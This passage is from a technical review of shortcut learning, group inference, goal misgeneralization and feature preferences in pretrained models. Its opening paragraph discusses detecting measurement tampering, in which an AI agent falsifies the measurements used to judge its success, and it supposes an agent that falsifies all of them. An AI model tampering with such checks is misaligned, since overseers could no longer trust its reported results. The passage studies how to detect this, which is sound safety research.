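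Daniels and colleagues tested this on two existing benchmarks, using small language models with 350 million and one billion parameters. They treated the untrusted cases as unlabelled, about 10 per cent of which had falsely positive measurements. Tampering never occurred when the outcome was truly good, so they trained the heads to disagree in one direction only.

ACE separated real from fake successes better than DivDis on both benchmarks, and both methods beat simple baselines. A probe trained to detect evidence of tampering did best on both, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961, though ACE came within one point of it on the first. The probe learns from untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict each other, so it depends on some tampering being incomplete. ACE doesn't use the untrusted measurements, so it might work even if an agent always falsified all of them, but the experiments didn't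 test this.

### The same limit in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does as well as one that has learned to find cheese when the cheese is in that corner, but it goes to the wrong place when the cheese is elsewhere. This failure, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization.

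Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average reward at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average can therefore produce such a mouse whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst regret instead. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a maze $\theta$ and the return of the agent's policy $\pi$:

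$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary picks the mazes where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret provably also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever the mixture of mazes. This objective is close to Group DRO's, but the adversary finds the neglected cases, so nobody has to annotate them.

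Training on a fixed mixture of mazes produced corner-seeking mice until about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 per cent did. Results depended on how well the adversary could estimate regret. In a harder game with keys and chests, a version that estimated the best possible return from past scores did worse than ordinary training, because high scores in the important mazes were too rare.

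When every training maze had the cheese in its usual place, an adversary that could only reuse sampled mazes had no mazes with the cheese elsewhere to select. One method still worked, but only when its random edits could turn an ordinary maze into one that distinguishes the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can train in such mazes and that the reward there is reliable. A simulator can often create them by moving the cheese. A hospital that has X-rays only of treated patients can't generate images of untreated patients as easily, and someone would also have to label those images with the correct diagnoses.

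### What replaces the learned-first assumption

DivDis and ACE don't need the shortcut to be easier to learn than the core feature. If one head learns birds and the other backgrounds, these methods use extra labels to choose which head to keep. Lin and colleagues proved that these labels provide information that inputs and ordinary training labels can't. D-BAT is still affected by relative difficulty because its first network has to rely mostly on one feature. Daniels and colleagues found that D-BAT did poorly on datasets where neither feature was much simpler than the other.

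The methods instead assume that the unlabelled data contain exceptions in a suitable proportion, and that the network's heads will differ on the features people care about. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can disagree over unrelated features while still fitting the labelled data. For example, one head might use the bird's colour and the other the brightness of the picture, with neither learning what makes a bird a waterbird.

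A few labels can't rule this out. With two classes and two heads, exactly one head is right on each example where they disagree, so the better head always gets at least half of these right, even if both are useless. Labels on these examples also give no information about the examples where both heads are wrong. Lee and colleagues give a formula for how many randomly chosen labels are enough to identify the better head, but this only ranks the heads. If their accuracies differ by 50 points, 35 labels are enough to rank them with 95 per cent confidence.

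Showing that the chosen head has learned the core feature requires labelled examples drawn at random from every group. A head that gets 16 out of 16 minority examples right is probably at least 83 per cent accurate on that group, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing at least 95 per cent accuracy at the same confidence would take about 59 correct answers in a row. Some of the examples should come from a source that supplied neither the labelled nor the unlabelled data, in case the head has only learned to tell those two datasets apart.

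Researchers could also change the shortcut while keeping the core feature the same, for example by pasting the same bird onto a new background, and check whether the head's prediction changes. Another check is to train the same architecture on labelled data without the correlation, to find out how well it can learn the core feature. In that comparison on the four-block images, DivDis had hardly learned the vehicle feature, although a network of the same kind could learn it, and no method of choosing between the heads can fix that.

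## Choosing when to stop the first model without group labels

Even when the training data contain minority examples, a method that relies on early errors has to stop training the first model at the right time. XRM and Kumar's blur test avoid this choice by using fully trained networks. Just Train Twice does not avoid it, and its developers used group labels on a validation set to choose when to stop. Researchers disagree about whether this choice can be made well without group labels.

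### Stopping too early or too late

A formula in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* shows what happens if training stops too early. Suppose there are two classes, the correlation strength is $\rho$, and the first model's answer matches the shortcut in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples in every group. Minority examples then make up this share of its errors:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

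At a correlation strength of 0.95, as in Waterbirds, minority examples make up 5 per cent of the errors when the model is still guessing ($\varepsilon=0.5$), the same share as in the full dataset. Their share rises to 32 per cent when the model follows the background 90 per cent of the time, and to 72 per cent when it does so 98 per cent of the time. They make up more than half of the errors only once the model follows the background more than 95 per cent of the time.

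If training stops too late, the first network has fitted most of the minority examples, so the error set no longer includes them. Suppose it still misclassifies five of the 240 minority examples in Waterbirds. With a weight of 100, those five count as much as 500 other pictures, but the final network can memorize them and keep using the background.

Liu and colleagues varied the first model's stopping epoch in Just Train Twice between 20 and 100 on Waterbirds. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high only when the first model had trained for about 40 to 60 epochs. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained on the same dataset relied almost entirely on the background after one epoch. The heavily restricted first model in Just Train Twice learned much more slowly, so a rule such as "stop in the first few epochs" doesn't carry over from one training setup to another.

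For their main results, Liu and colleagues chose among 40, 50 and 60 epochs on Waterbirds, and between one and two on the other datasets. All three Waterbirds options were already in the range that worked well, which means that much of the tuning had happened before the final search began.

The table shows worst-group accuracy after tuning all settings on the validation set for either average or worst-group accuracy. The CVaR DRO method keeps training on whichever examples currently have the highest loss.

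| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Tuning for average accuracy usually led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights. A first model trained that way fits nearly all its training data, so it leaves few errors to upweight. This may be why Just Train Twice fell to 62.5 per cent, close to the 60.0 per cent that Sagawa and colleagues got from a network that fitted every training example.

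Timing can't fully explain the losses, though. Learning from Failure lost the most, 34 points on Waterbirds and 53 on CelebA, even though its biased network has no separate stopping epoch.

A small validation set can be enough. With a tenth of the usual validation examples, Just Train Twice reached 86.9 per cent accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1 on CelebA, about the same as with all of them. With a twentieth, accuracy fell to 76.0 on Waterbirds but was 82.2 on CelebA. A caption in the paper wrongly places the drop on CelebA. The main text matches the figures, reporting that accuracy stays high with 119 Waterbirds examples (a tenth) and 993 CelebA examples (a twentieth).

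A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 pictures. If waterbirds are as rare there as in the training set, about seven show waterbirds on land, and each one changes that group's accuracy by 14 percentage points. The CelebA sample probably had only eight or nine blond men, so the good result there may be partly due to luck or to the short list of settings.

### What validation labels add

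Group labels on validation data do more than help with timing. They also determine which feature counts as the shortcut. In the coloured digits of Lin and colleagues, shape matches the label in 75 per cent of the images and colour in 85 per cent. Suppose a practitioner has one classifier that uses only shape and another that uses only colour, and wants to choose between them by worst-group accuracy:

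| Groups defined by label and | Classifier that uses shape | Classifier that uses colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 75% | 0% |
| Shape | 0% | 85% |

Both rows use the same images, labels and classifiers, and differ only in the group annotations, which reverse the choice. Part of a method's reported gain may therefore come from the group annotations in the validation set rather than from what the first model learned early in training.

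Tuning with group labels could account for a large part of Just Train Twice's gain over standard training. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier study in which standard training, tuned with group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 77.8 per cent on CelebA. This matches Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and is within 4 points of it on CelebA. But Liu and colleagues got much lower figures when they tuned standard training with group labels, so the result depends heavily on which settings a researcher tries.

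Validation data can reveal the shortcut even without group annotations. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so choosing a model by its overall accuracy on that set penalises reliance on the background.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses a reference set to help weight training examples. Its method reached 90.9 per cent on the worst group of Waterbirds with validation group labels and 89.3 per cent without them. However, the paper says the validation data must be representative of the test data, and building such a set for Waterbirds required knowing that the background was the problem.

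### Choosing models on inferred groups

Several methods replace the true validation groups with inferred ones. An early example is *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022), which clusters the training images, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and tunes on the resulting groups.

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, propose a method called EVaLS, short for environment-based validation and loss-based sampling. It starts from an ordinary, fully trained network:

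1. Split the held-out data at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, take the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss from each class, and retrain the network's last layer on them.
3. Divide the second half into two environments with EIIL, and divide each environment by class.
4. Repeat step 2 with different values of $k$ and other settings, and keep the model with the best accuracy on its worst inferred group.

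The high-loss examples should contain many minority examples and the low-loss ones mostly majority examples, so together they can be roughly balanced. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove when this is possible, assuming that the network's outputs for the minority and the majority of a class follow two bell curves. If the minority's curve is at least as wide as the majority's, some pair of cut-offs always gives equal numbers of both. If it is narrower, the minority's share of the class must be at least

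$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{(\mu_{\mathrm{maj}}-\mu_{\min})^2}{2(\sigma_{\mathrm{maj}}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2)}-\log\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{maj}}}{\sigma_{\min}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations, and a further condition must hold. With standard deviations of 2 for the majority and 1 for the minority, a minority of 10 per cent needs means about 3 apart, and one of 5 per cent needs them about 3.7 apart. The proof allows tails of different sizes, whereas EVaLS takes equally many examples from each, so balance is not guaranteed in practice.

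The table compares worst-group accuracy when EVaLS chose its settings with true group labels and with inferred groups.

| Dataset | True group labels | Inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| CelebA | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| UrbanCars | 83.5% | 82.1% |

Without the labels, performance fell by at most 1.4 points on average, although the standard deviation on Waterbirds rose from 0.3 to 3.1 points. CelebA is probably the cleaner test, because on Waterbirds, retraining on validation data with balanced backgrounds would weaken the shortcut by itself.

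Ghaznavi and colleagues don't apply EVaLS to CivilComments or MultiNLI because EIIL failed to separate the groups there. In Waterbirds, the minority's share of the waterbirds differed by 50.5 percentage points between the two inferred environments. In the toxic class of CivilComments, the difference was only 0.8 points. Calculating this difference requires group labels, so a practitioner without them couldn't use it to check whether the method suits a new dataset.

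True labels can also be worse than none if they leave out a shortcut. In another experiment, each image showed a photographed object above a red or green picture of either a digit or an item of clothing. The lower picture's colour and type were both shortcuts, but only its type was annotated. EVaLS was more accurate on the worst group without these annotations than when it used them to choose its settings. Retraining the last layer on groups based on the annotations gave even lower worst-group accuracy.

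Ghaznavi and colleagues say their results are consistent with the impossibility proof of Lin and colleagues, because EVaLS only reduces a trained model's reliance on whatever shortcuts it has learned. They are right, but EVaLS still requires that the model relied mainly on the shortcut, both to find high-loss examples and to infer environments with EIIL.

Tsirigotis and colleagues infer groups using a network that is less likely to fit every training example. They pretrain it on the training images without labels, freeze it, and train only a linear classifier on top to predict the class. They use the classifier's prediction as a proxy for the shortcut. They then train the final network much as in memorization-aware training, adjusting for how often each label occurs with each prediction.

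The same predictions provide the validation score. With $K$ classes, it is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{\hat y}\mathrm{Acc}(S_{y,\hat y}),$$

where $S_{y,\hat y}$ contains the validation examples with label $y$ for which the first network predicts $\hat y$. On Waterbirds and CelebA they used the lowest of these accuracies instead of the average.

This score can fail in the same way as an error set from a model that trained for too long. If the first network classifies nearly everything correctly, few examples remain where $y$ and $\hat y$ differ, and the score becomes ordinary accuracy. Across many settings on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the score correlated with balanced test accuracy at 0.82 when the first network was the frozen one with a linear classifier, and at 0.69 when the whole first network had trained on the labels. The confidence intervals overlap slightly.

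Without group labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.5 on CelebA. A related method that trained both networks together and used group labels for validation reached 90.5 and 88.1. But Tsirigotis and colleagues use their score to tune the number of training steps for the first network, among other settings. Changing the number of steps also changes the inferred groups, so when they compare two models, they may be scoring them on different groups.

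The more recent *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* repeatedly splits examples by whether a network classifies them correctly, and stops when accuracy on the worst inferred group falls clearly below its highest value so far. The method reached 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.1 per cent on CelebA without group labels. According to the paper, the splits miss the minority if its features are easy to learn, and the stopping rule may end the splitting too soon if accuracy on the worst inferred group falls faster than true worst-group accuracy.

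Inferred groups can also be useless for choosing a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested groups from SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps of what a network responds to. On the Follicles dataset, validation accuracy on these groups had no meaningful relation to test accuracy, so using it to choose a model was about as good as picking one at random. The relation was fragile even with true labels. A possible explanation given in the paper is that SpRAy had found a different shortcut, but there were no labels to check this.

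### Removing the stopping epoch but keeping the tuning

Automatic Feature Reweighting trains its first model to convergence, so there is no stopping epoch to choose. The weight of a held-out example is proportional to

$$\beta_y\,e^{-\gamma \hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, $\beta_y$ corrects for class imbalance, and $\gamma$ determines how strongly poor predictions count. Compared with an example at $\hat p=0.99$, one from the same class at 0.1 gets 2.4 times the weight if $\gamma$ is 1, 35 times if it is 4, and over 1,200 times if it is 8.

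Qiu and colleagues, who developed this method, state plainly that they still tune it for worst-group accuracy on annotated validation data. Tuned in this way, it reached 90.4 per cent on Waterbirds and 82.0 on CelebA. They also ran it with fixed values of $\gamma$, for 100 steps and without a penalty for moving away from the original last layer:

| $\gamma$ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
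| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% |

Seven of the eight results beat standard training, most by a wide margin, so a poor choice hurts far less than in Just Train Twice. But using the best Waterbirds value on CelebA loses 9 points compared with CelebA's own best value, and using the best CelebA value on Waterbirds loses 8.

On Waterbirds, five annotated validation examples were enough to get nearly the full benefit of tuning, probably because Qiu and colleagues searched only values of $\gamma$ between 4 and 20. On CelebA, they searched only between 1 and 3. Almost any value within those ranges works fairly well. Someone with a new dataset would first have to find the right range, and five examples might not be enough for that.

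### A comparison under one rule

Published comparisons use different selection rules. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels to choose the final version of every model, even for methods designed to work without them. When no group labels are available, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class.

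*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a deciding test. It compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, with 16 random combinations of settings for each method. One part of the study used no group labels at all and chose settings by worst-class accuracy. The table averages the worst-group results separately for the four standard benchmarks and the other eight datasets.

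| Datasets | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Learning from Failure | Class resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments | 64.1% | 58.9% | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| Eight others | 57.8% | 60.7% | 51.0% | 62.5% |

Just Train Twice scored 2 points higher than standard training on Waterbirds but 9 points lower on CelebA. Most of its gain on the other eight datasets came from two sets of chest X-rays with a rare class. On one of them, CheXpert, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7 to 60.4 per cent, but sampling the classes equally often raised it to 74.3 per cent.

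Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared rules that need no group labels for deciding when to stop training, and worst-class accuracy worked best. Across six datasets, using it gave results an average of 1.8 points below those from stopping at the best moment, compared with 15.0 points below for overall accuracy. Worst-class accuracy can still miss a small group. Blond men are 6 per cent of the blond people in CelebA, so raising accuracy on them from 47 to 81 per cent adds only about 2 points to accuracy on the blond class. A rule like this may therefore be better suited to methods that balance classes than to methods that look for exceptions within a class.

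The study doesn't settle the matter, because it predates EVaLS, omits XRM and Automatic Feature Reweighting, and classifies only two of its eight additional datasets as containing a spurious correlation. A decisive comparison would test these newer methods alongside Just Train Twice, SPARE and class resampling on datasets that nobody used to develop any of them, including some with shortcuts only slightly easier to learn than the core feature and some with no shortcut.

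One team would annotate the groups and keep the labels secret. A second team would fix the range of settings for every method in advance, including the stopping epochs, and apply a single selection rule to validation data with the same skew as the training data. The first team would then score the chosen models and the best model each method produced at any setting. If Just Train Twice did well at its best setting but no better than class resampling at the chosen setting, the early phase would contain useful information that practitioners can't find without group labels. If it did no better than class resampling even at its best setting, finding the right epoch would not be the main problem.

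## How pretraining changes which feature is learned first

The theorems behind the learned-first assumption mostly describe networks that start from random weights. In practice, people usually take a network pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own task. Such a network can already compute many features, perhaps including the core feature, before fine-tuning begins.

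Pretraining doesn't always prevent a network from relying on a shortcut early in training. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) notes that much earlier work on Waterbirds, including that of Sagawa and colleagues, started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Even so, Sagawa and colleagues' network relied almost entirely on the background after one epoch.

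### Accessibility instead of complexity

Which feature a network learns first during fine-tuning depends much more on how accessible each feature already is inside the network than on how hard it is to compute from the raw input. A product of 10 entries, as in the Boolean experiments, is very hard to learn from scratch. But if pretraining has already produced a neuron that outputs this product, fine-tuning only has to give that neuron a weight in the last layer.

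A simple calculation makes this more precise. Suppose a pretrained network's embedding of an example is $c\,u_c+a\,u_s$, plus variation unrelated to the label. Here $c$ and $a$ are the values of the core feature and the shortcut, each +1 or −1, and $u_c$ and $u_s$ are directions at right angles to each other. The label equals $c$, and the shortcut agrees with it in a share $\alpha$ of the examples. If the last layer starts at zero, the first gradient step changes an example's output by an amount proportional to

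$$c\,\|u_c\|^2+a\,(2\alpha-1)\,\|u_s\|^2.$$

In a minority example $a=-c$, so the output moves towards the wrong label exactly when

$$(2\alpha-1)\,\|u_s\|^2>\|u_c\|^2.$$

The theorems for networks trained from scratch give the same condition on strength and correlation, but here pretraining determines the lengths of $u_c$ and $u_s$. A network pretrained to tell bird species apart would presumably have a long $u_c$, and one pretrained to recognise landscapes would have a long $u_s$. The two networks could then learn the features of the same dataset in opposite orders. The calculation covers only the last layer at the start of training, and fine-tuning the whole network also changes the embedding.

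### Pretrained and untrained networks on the same images

Qiu, Kuang and Goel compared networks with and without pretraining on domino images. The core feature was whether a photograph showed a car or a truck, and they tried three shortcuts of increasing difficulty: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 7 and 9, and dresses and coats. Pretrained networks kept a low correlation with the shortcut throughout training, even when the shortcut agreed with the label more often. Before any further training, a linear classifier can often predict the core feature very accurately from a pretrained network's representations. This is probably because ImageNet contains many vehicles and no handwritten digits.

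Such a network may have no epoch at which its errors identify the minority group. It would probably misclassify mostly unusual or unclear vehicles, and upweighting those would do little to reduce any reliance on the digits.

On Waterbirds, networks that started from random weights failed to learn the core feature at all, which isn't surprising with only 4,795 training pictures. The errors of such a network might identify the minority very well, but a final model also trained from scratch couldn't learn to recognize the birds, however much weight the minority pictures received. One could train the identification model from scratch and use a pretrained network as the final model, but the first model might then find a shortcut that the final model wouldn't have used and miss one that it would.

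Qiu and colleagues think pretraining obscures the dynamics of feature learning, which is a good reason to study networks trained from scratch. But this also means their results, including the failures of group inference on harder shortcuts, may not carry over to fine-tuning pretrained networks.

### Both features are already there

Last-layer retraining gives the most direct evidence about what a network contains. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version deep feature reweighting:

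1. Train a network on the biased data in the standard way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset with equally many examples from each group.

The frozen part of the network never changes, so any improvement must come from features the network already computes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds, from 46.9 to 88.3 on CelebA, from 65.9 to 74.7 on MultiNLI and from 55.6 to 70.1 on CivilComments. The method needs group labels for the small dataset, so it doesn't replace group inference where nobody can supply those labels.

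Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them with and without backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Tested on ordinary pictures | Tested on birds against plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
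| Birds against plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had never trained on a waterbird on land. It did badly when the background and bird conflicted, but almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. So it could recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

This also happens without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on domino images with the digits 0 and 1 as the shortcut. When the correlation between the shortcut and the label was complete, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new last layer could still recover the core feature accurately when that feature was another pair of digits or two kinds of clothing, but not when it was cars and trucks. At correlations of 95 and 99 per cent, a new last layer could recover all three core features.

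A finished network that contains both the shortcut and the core feature may have learned them in either order. To test what pretraining had already supplied, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new last layer to pretrained networks without first fine-tuning them on the target data. On Waterbirds, the standard ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2 per cent this way, compared with 92.9 after fine-tuning. ConvNeXt Large, a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, reached 94.0 per cent before fine-tuning and 94.3 after. On CelebA, the best result was 88.3 per cent without fine-tuning and 92.2 with it.

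"Learned first" is slightly misleading for Waterbirds. A pretrained network can already tell the birds apart before training starts, but it relies on the background first. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of feature learning, and the same caution seems right for claims about learning order.

How much a network relies on the shortcut also depends on its initial weights. Izmailov and colleagues used the same standard method to train 78 models with different architectures and pretraining on Waterbirds. Many had a worst-group accuracy of around 20 per cent, while ConvNeXt Large reached 88.9 per cent. This is higher than the 86.7 per cent that Just Train Twice achieved with a ResNet-50, and it leaves far fewer errors for group inference to correct. Models trained from random weights were uncompetitive on Waterbirds and on a dataset of satellite images,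 but only moderately worse than pretrained models on CelebA, which has far more training images than Waterbirds.

Retraining the last layer can underestimate what a network has learned. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by training a classifier on features from all layers.

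### What pretraining can't repair

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining does not make fine-tuned networks resistant to shortcuts in general, even if it makes core features accessible. They found that pretraining helps with inputs unlike anything in the training data, but not with biases inside that data.

Their theorem concerns logistic regression on inputs that vary only within some subspace $W$, in a case where the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

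$$\hat w=w^*+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{\text{init}}.$$

The training data alone determine $w^*$. Training never changes the second term, which is the part of the initial weights orthogonal to $W$.

Suppose a model has a weight $w_c$ on the core feature and $w_s$ on the shortcut. If the two features are equal in every training example, the data determine only the sum $w_c+w_s$. The difference $w_c-w_s$ keeps its initial value, and it determines the model's prediction when the features conflict. If pretraining starts the model with $w_c > w_s$, the trained model is therefore right on every minority example. But if the features differ in even a few training examples, the inputs vary in both directions and the initial weights no longer affect the final model. In this simple setting, pretraining matters most when minority groups are absent from the training data.

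To test the idea on deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet pictures so that the tint correlated with the label in training but not in the test data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, CLIP and AugReg, and compared each with networks trained from scratch that were equally accurate on ordinary data. The pretrained models were hardly any more robust to the loss of this correlation, but they were much more robust when the test pictures had tints that never appeared in training.

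This conflicts less with the domino results than it seems. The comparison holds ordinary accuracy fixed, so it leaves out any robustness that a pretrained network gains by being more accurate overall. A tint is also easy for a pretrained network to detect, whereas the difference between two handwritten digits may not be. The theorem describes the classifier at the end of training, but group inference depends on what happens during training. Pretraining could remove the early shortcut phase without changing the final classifier much.

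### Extractability in language models

Decoding accuracy is a poor measure of how accessible a feature is. Izmailov and colleagues could decode the background from a model fine-tuned on Waterbirds with a worst-group accuracy of about 91 per cent, close to their figure for the birds. Such similar accuracies don't explain why standard training favours one feature over the other.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, had already proposed a better measure for language models. Two features can both be decodable with high accuracy even though a classifier needs ten examples to find one and thousands to find the other. They therefore measure a feature's *extractability* by its minimum description length (MDL). They split a dataset labelled by the feature into successive blocks $B_1,B_2,\dots$, train a classifier on all earlier blocks, and add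 up its loss on each new one:

$$\mathrm{MDL}=-\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in B_k}\log_2 p_{k-1}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $p_{k-1}$ is the classifier trained on the blocks before $B_k$. A feature that the classifier picks up from the first few blocks has a low MDL. This is close to measuring the area under a learning curve, so it says something about speed as well as accuracy.

One study used 20 datasets in which a model had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The core feature was a rule of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, and the shortcut was a feature such as sentence length or the presence of a particular word. The study varied the share of training examples that had the shortcut without the core feature, from none to half, and measured the smallest share at which the model performed almost perfectly.

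The more extractable the core feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer training examples the model needed in which the shortcut didn't match the label. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was more extractable than the shortcut, models used it even if the shortcut matched the label in every training example. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that extractability causes this.

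*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later found the same bias in models fine-tuned with rewards instead of labelled examples.

The amount and type of pretraining also affect which features a model prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, can learn to prefer linguistic features over superficial ones through pretraining, but only with abundant data. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) prompted two GPT-3 models with ambiguous examples, without fine-tuning them. On MultiNLI, the original model tended to rely on shallow features such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to rely on meaning, so a shortcut-first assumption based on the original model would have been a poor guide to the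 other.

### A strength score for each feature

A study from August 2026 measured such preferences on a much larger scale, with 37 features of text. Some were superficial, such as capital letters or the passage's language. Others concerned content, such as whether the passage contains a lie or whether a reply is sycophantic (goes along with a user's false claim).

In each contest, two features that were completely correlated in the training data competed to be learned. For example, the author trained a classifier to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, then tested it on English code and Spanish prose. The classifier had learned to detect code if it grouped English code with Spanish code, and language if it grouped English code with English prose. The author trained on each of the 663 usable pairs in both orientations, for 1,326 contests. The main experiments either fine-tuned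 all of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, or trained a linear probe on its internal activations.

The author then gave every feature a single strength score, much like a chess rating. The difference between two scores should predict the outcome of a contest:

$$D_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B,$$

where $D_{AB}$ is how strongly the classifier favours feature $A$ over $B$, as an average of log-odds. With scores fitted to all the other pairs, this predicted the winner of a held-out pair in 92.4 per cent of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent for probes. Preferences were also highly consistent. When $A$ beat $B$ and $B$ beat $C$, $A$ beat $C$ in more than 98 per cent of cases with either method.

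So a pretrained model has something close to a fixed ranking of features, which researchers can measure before they know which two will coincide in a dataset. Several details limit how far the ranking can be used:

- **The ranking is unfavourable for safety work.** Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. Harmful advice became more competitive in a model with 27 billion parameters, but the overall picture changed little.
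- **Probes and fine-tuning rank features differently.** The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.63. For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how far it moved the model's average activations, as the calculation with $u_c$ and $u_s$ would suggest. For fine-tuning this relationship was much weaker.
- **Close contests are unpredictable.** When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs ended with a model that gave the same answer to almost everything. Repeating a run sometimes changed the winner.
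- **The direction of the correlation can matter.** When confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, the fine-tuned model learned mood. When the author reversed the pairing, it learned confidence.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely on it more, including in most cases where the model had favoured another feature. It barely affected probes. The proposed explanation is that the instruction changes the model's answer but not how the model represents the passage.

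Including some exceptions in the training data also helped, and their number mattered more than their share. In another test, the author added one whole group of exceptions, labelled by the weaker feature, and held out the other. The classifier handled the held-out group correctly in 69 per cent of cases, but failed systematically once the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7 (odds of roughly 330,000 to 1). Even correctly labelled exceptions may not overcome a very strong shortcut.

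The author thinks there is around an 80 per cent chance that the overall story is correct, but that at least one conclusion is probably wrong. An AI system ran many of the experiments, and language models wrote and labelled most of the passages, which the author only spot-checked. The study has no comparison with an untrained network. It also measures which feature wins at the end of training, so it supports a stable preference better than it supports separate learning phases.

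### Shortcuts without a training set

Large vision-language models answer questions about pictures without training on the specific task. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether these models still rely on shortcuts. They collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used GPT-4o and human reviewers to pick out errors caused by a misleading feature. For example, a model mistakes a person holding an umbrella in sunshine for someone standing in the rain. They then generated pictures with and without each feature, and kept the 124 features that lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models.

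All 15 models tested scored below chance on the original questions. The best got 37.9 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for guessing, although the same models got between 64 and 85 per cent of ordinary questions right. The original questions were all ones that GPT-4o had failed, which exaggerates the poor results, most of all for GPT-4o. On the generated pictures with the misleading feature, accuracy ranged from 23 to 51 per cent. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

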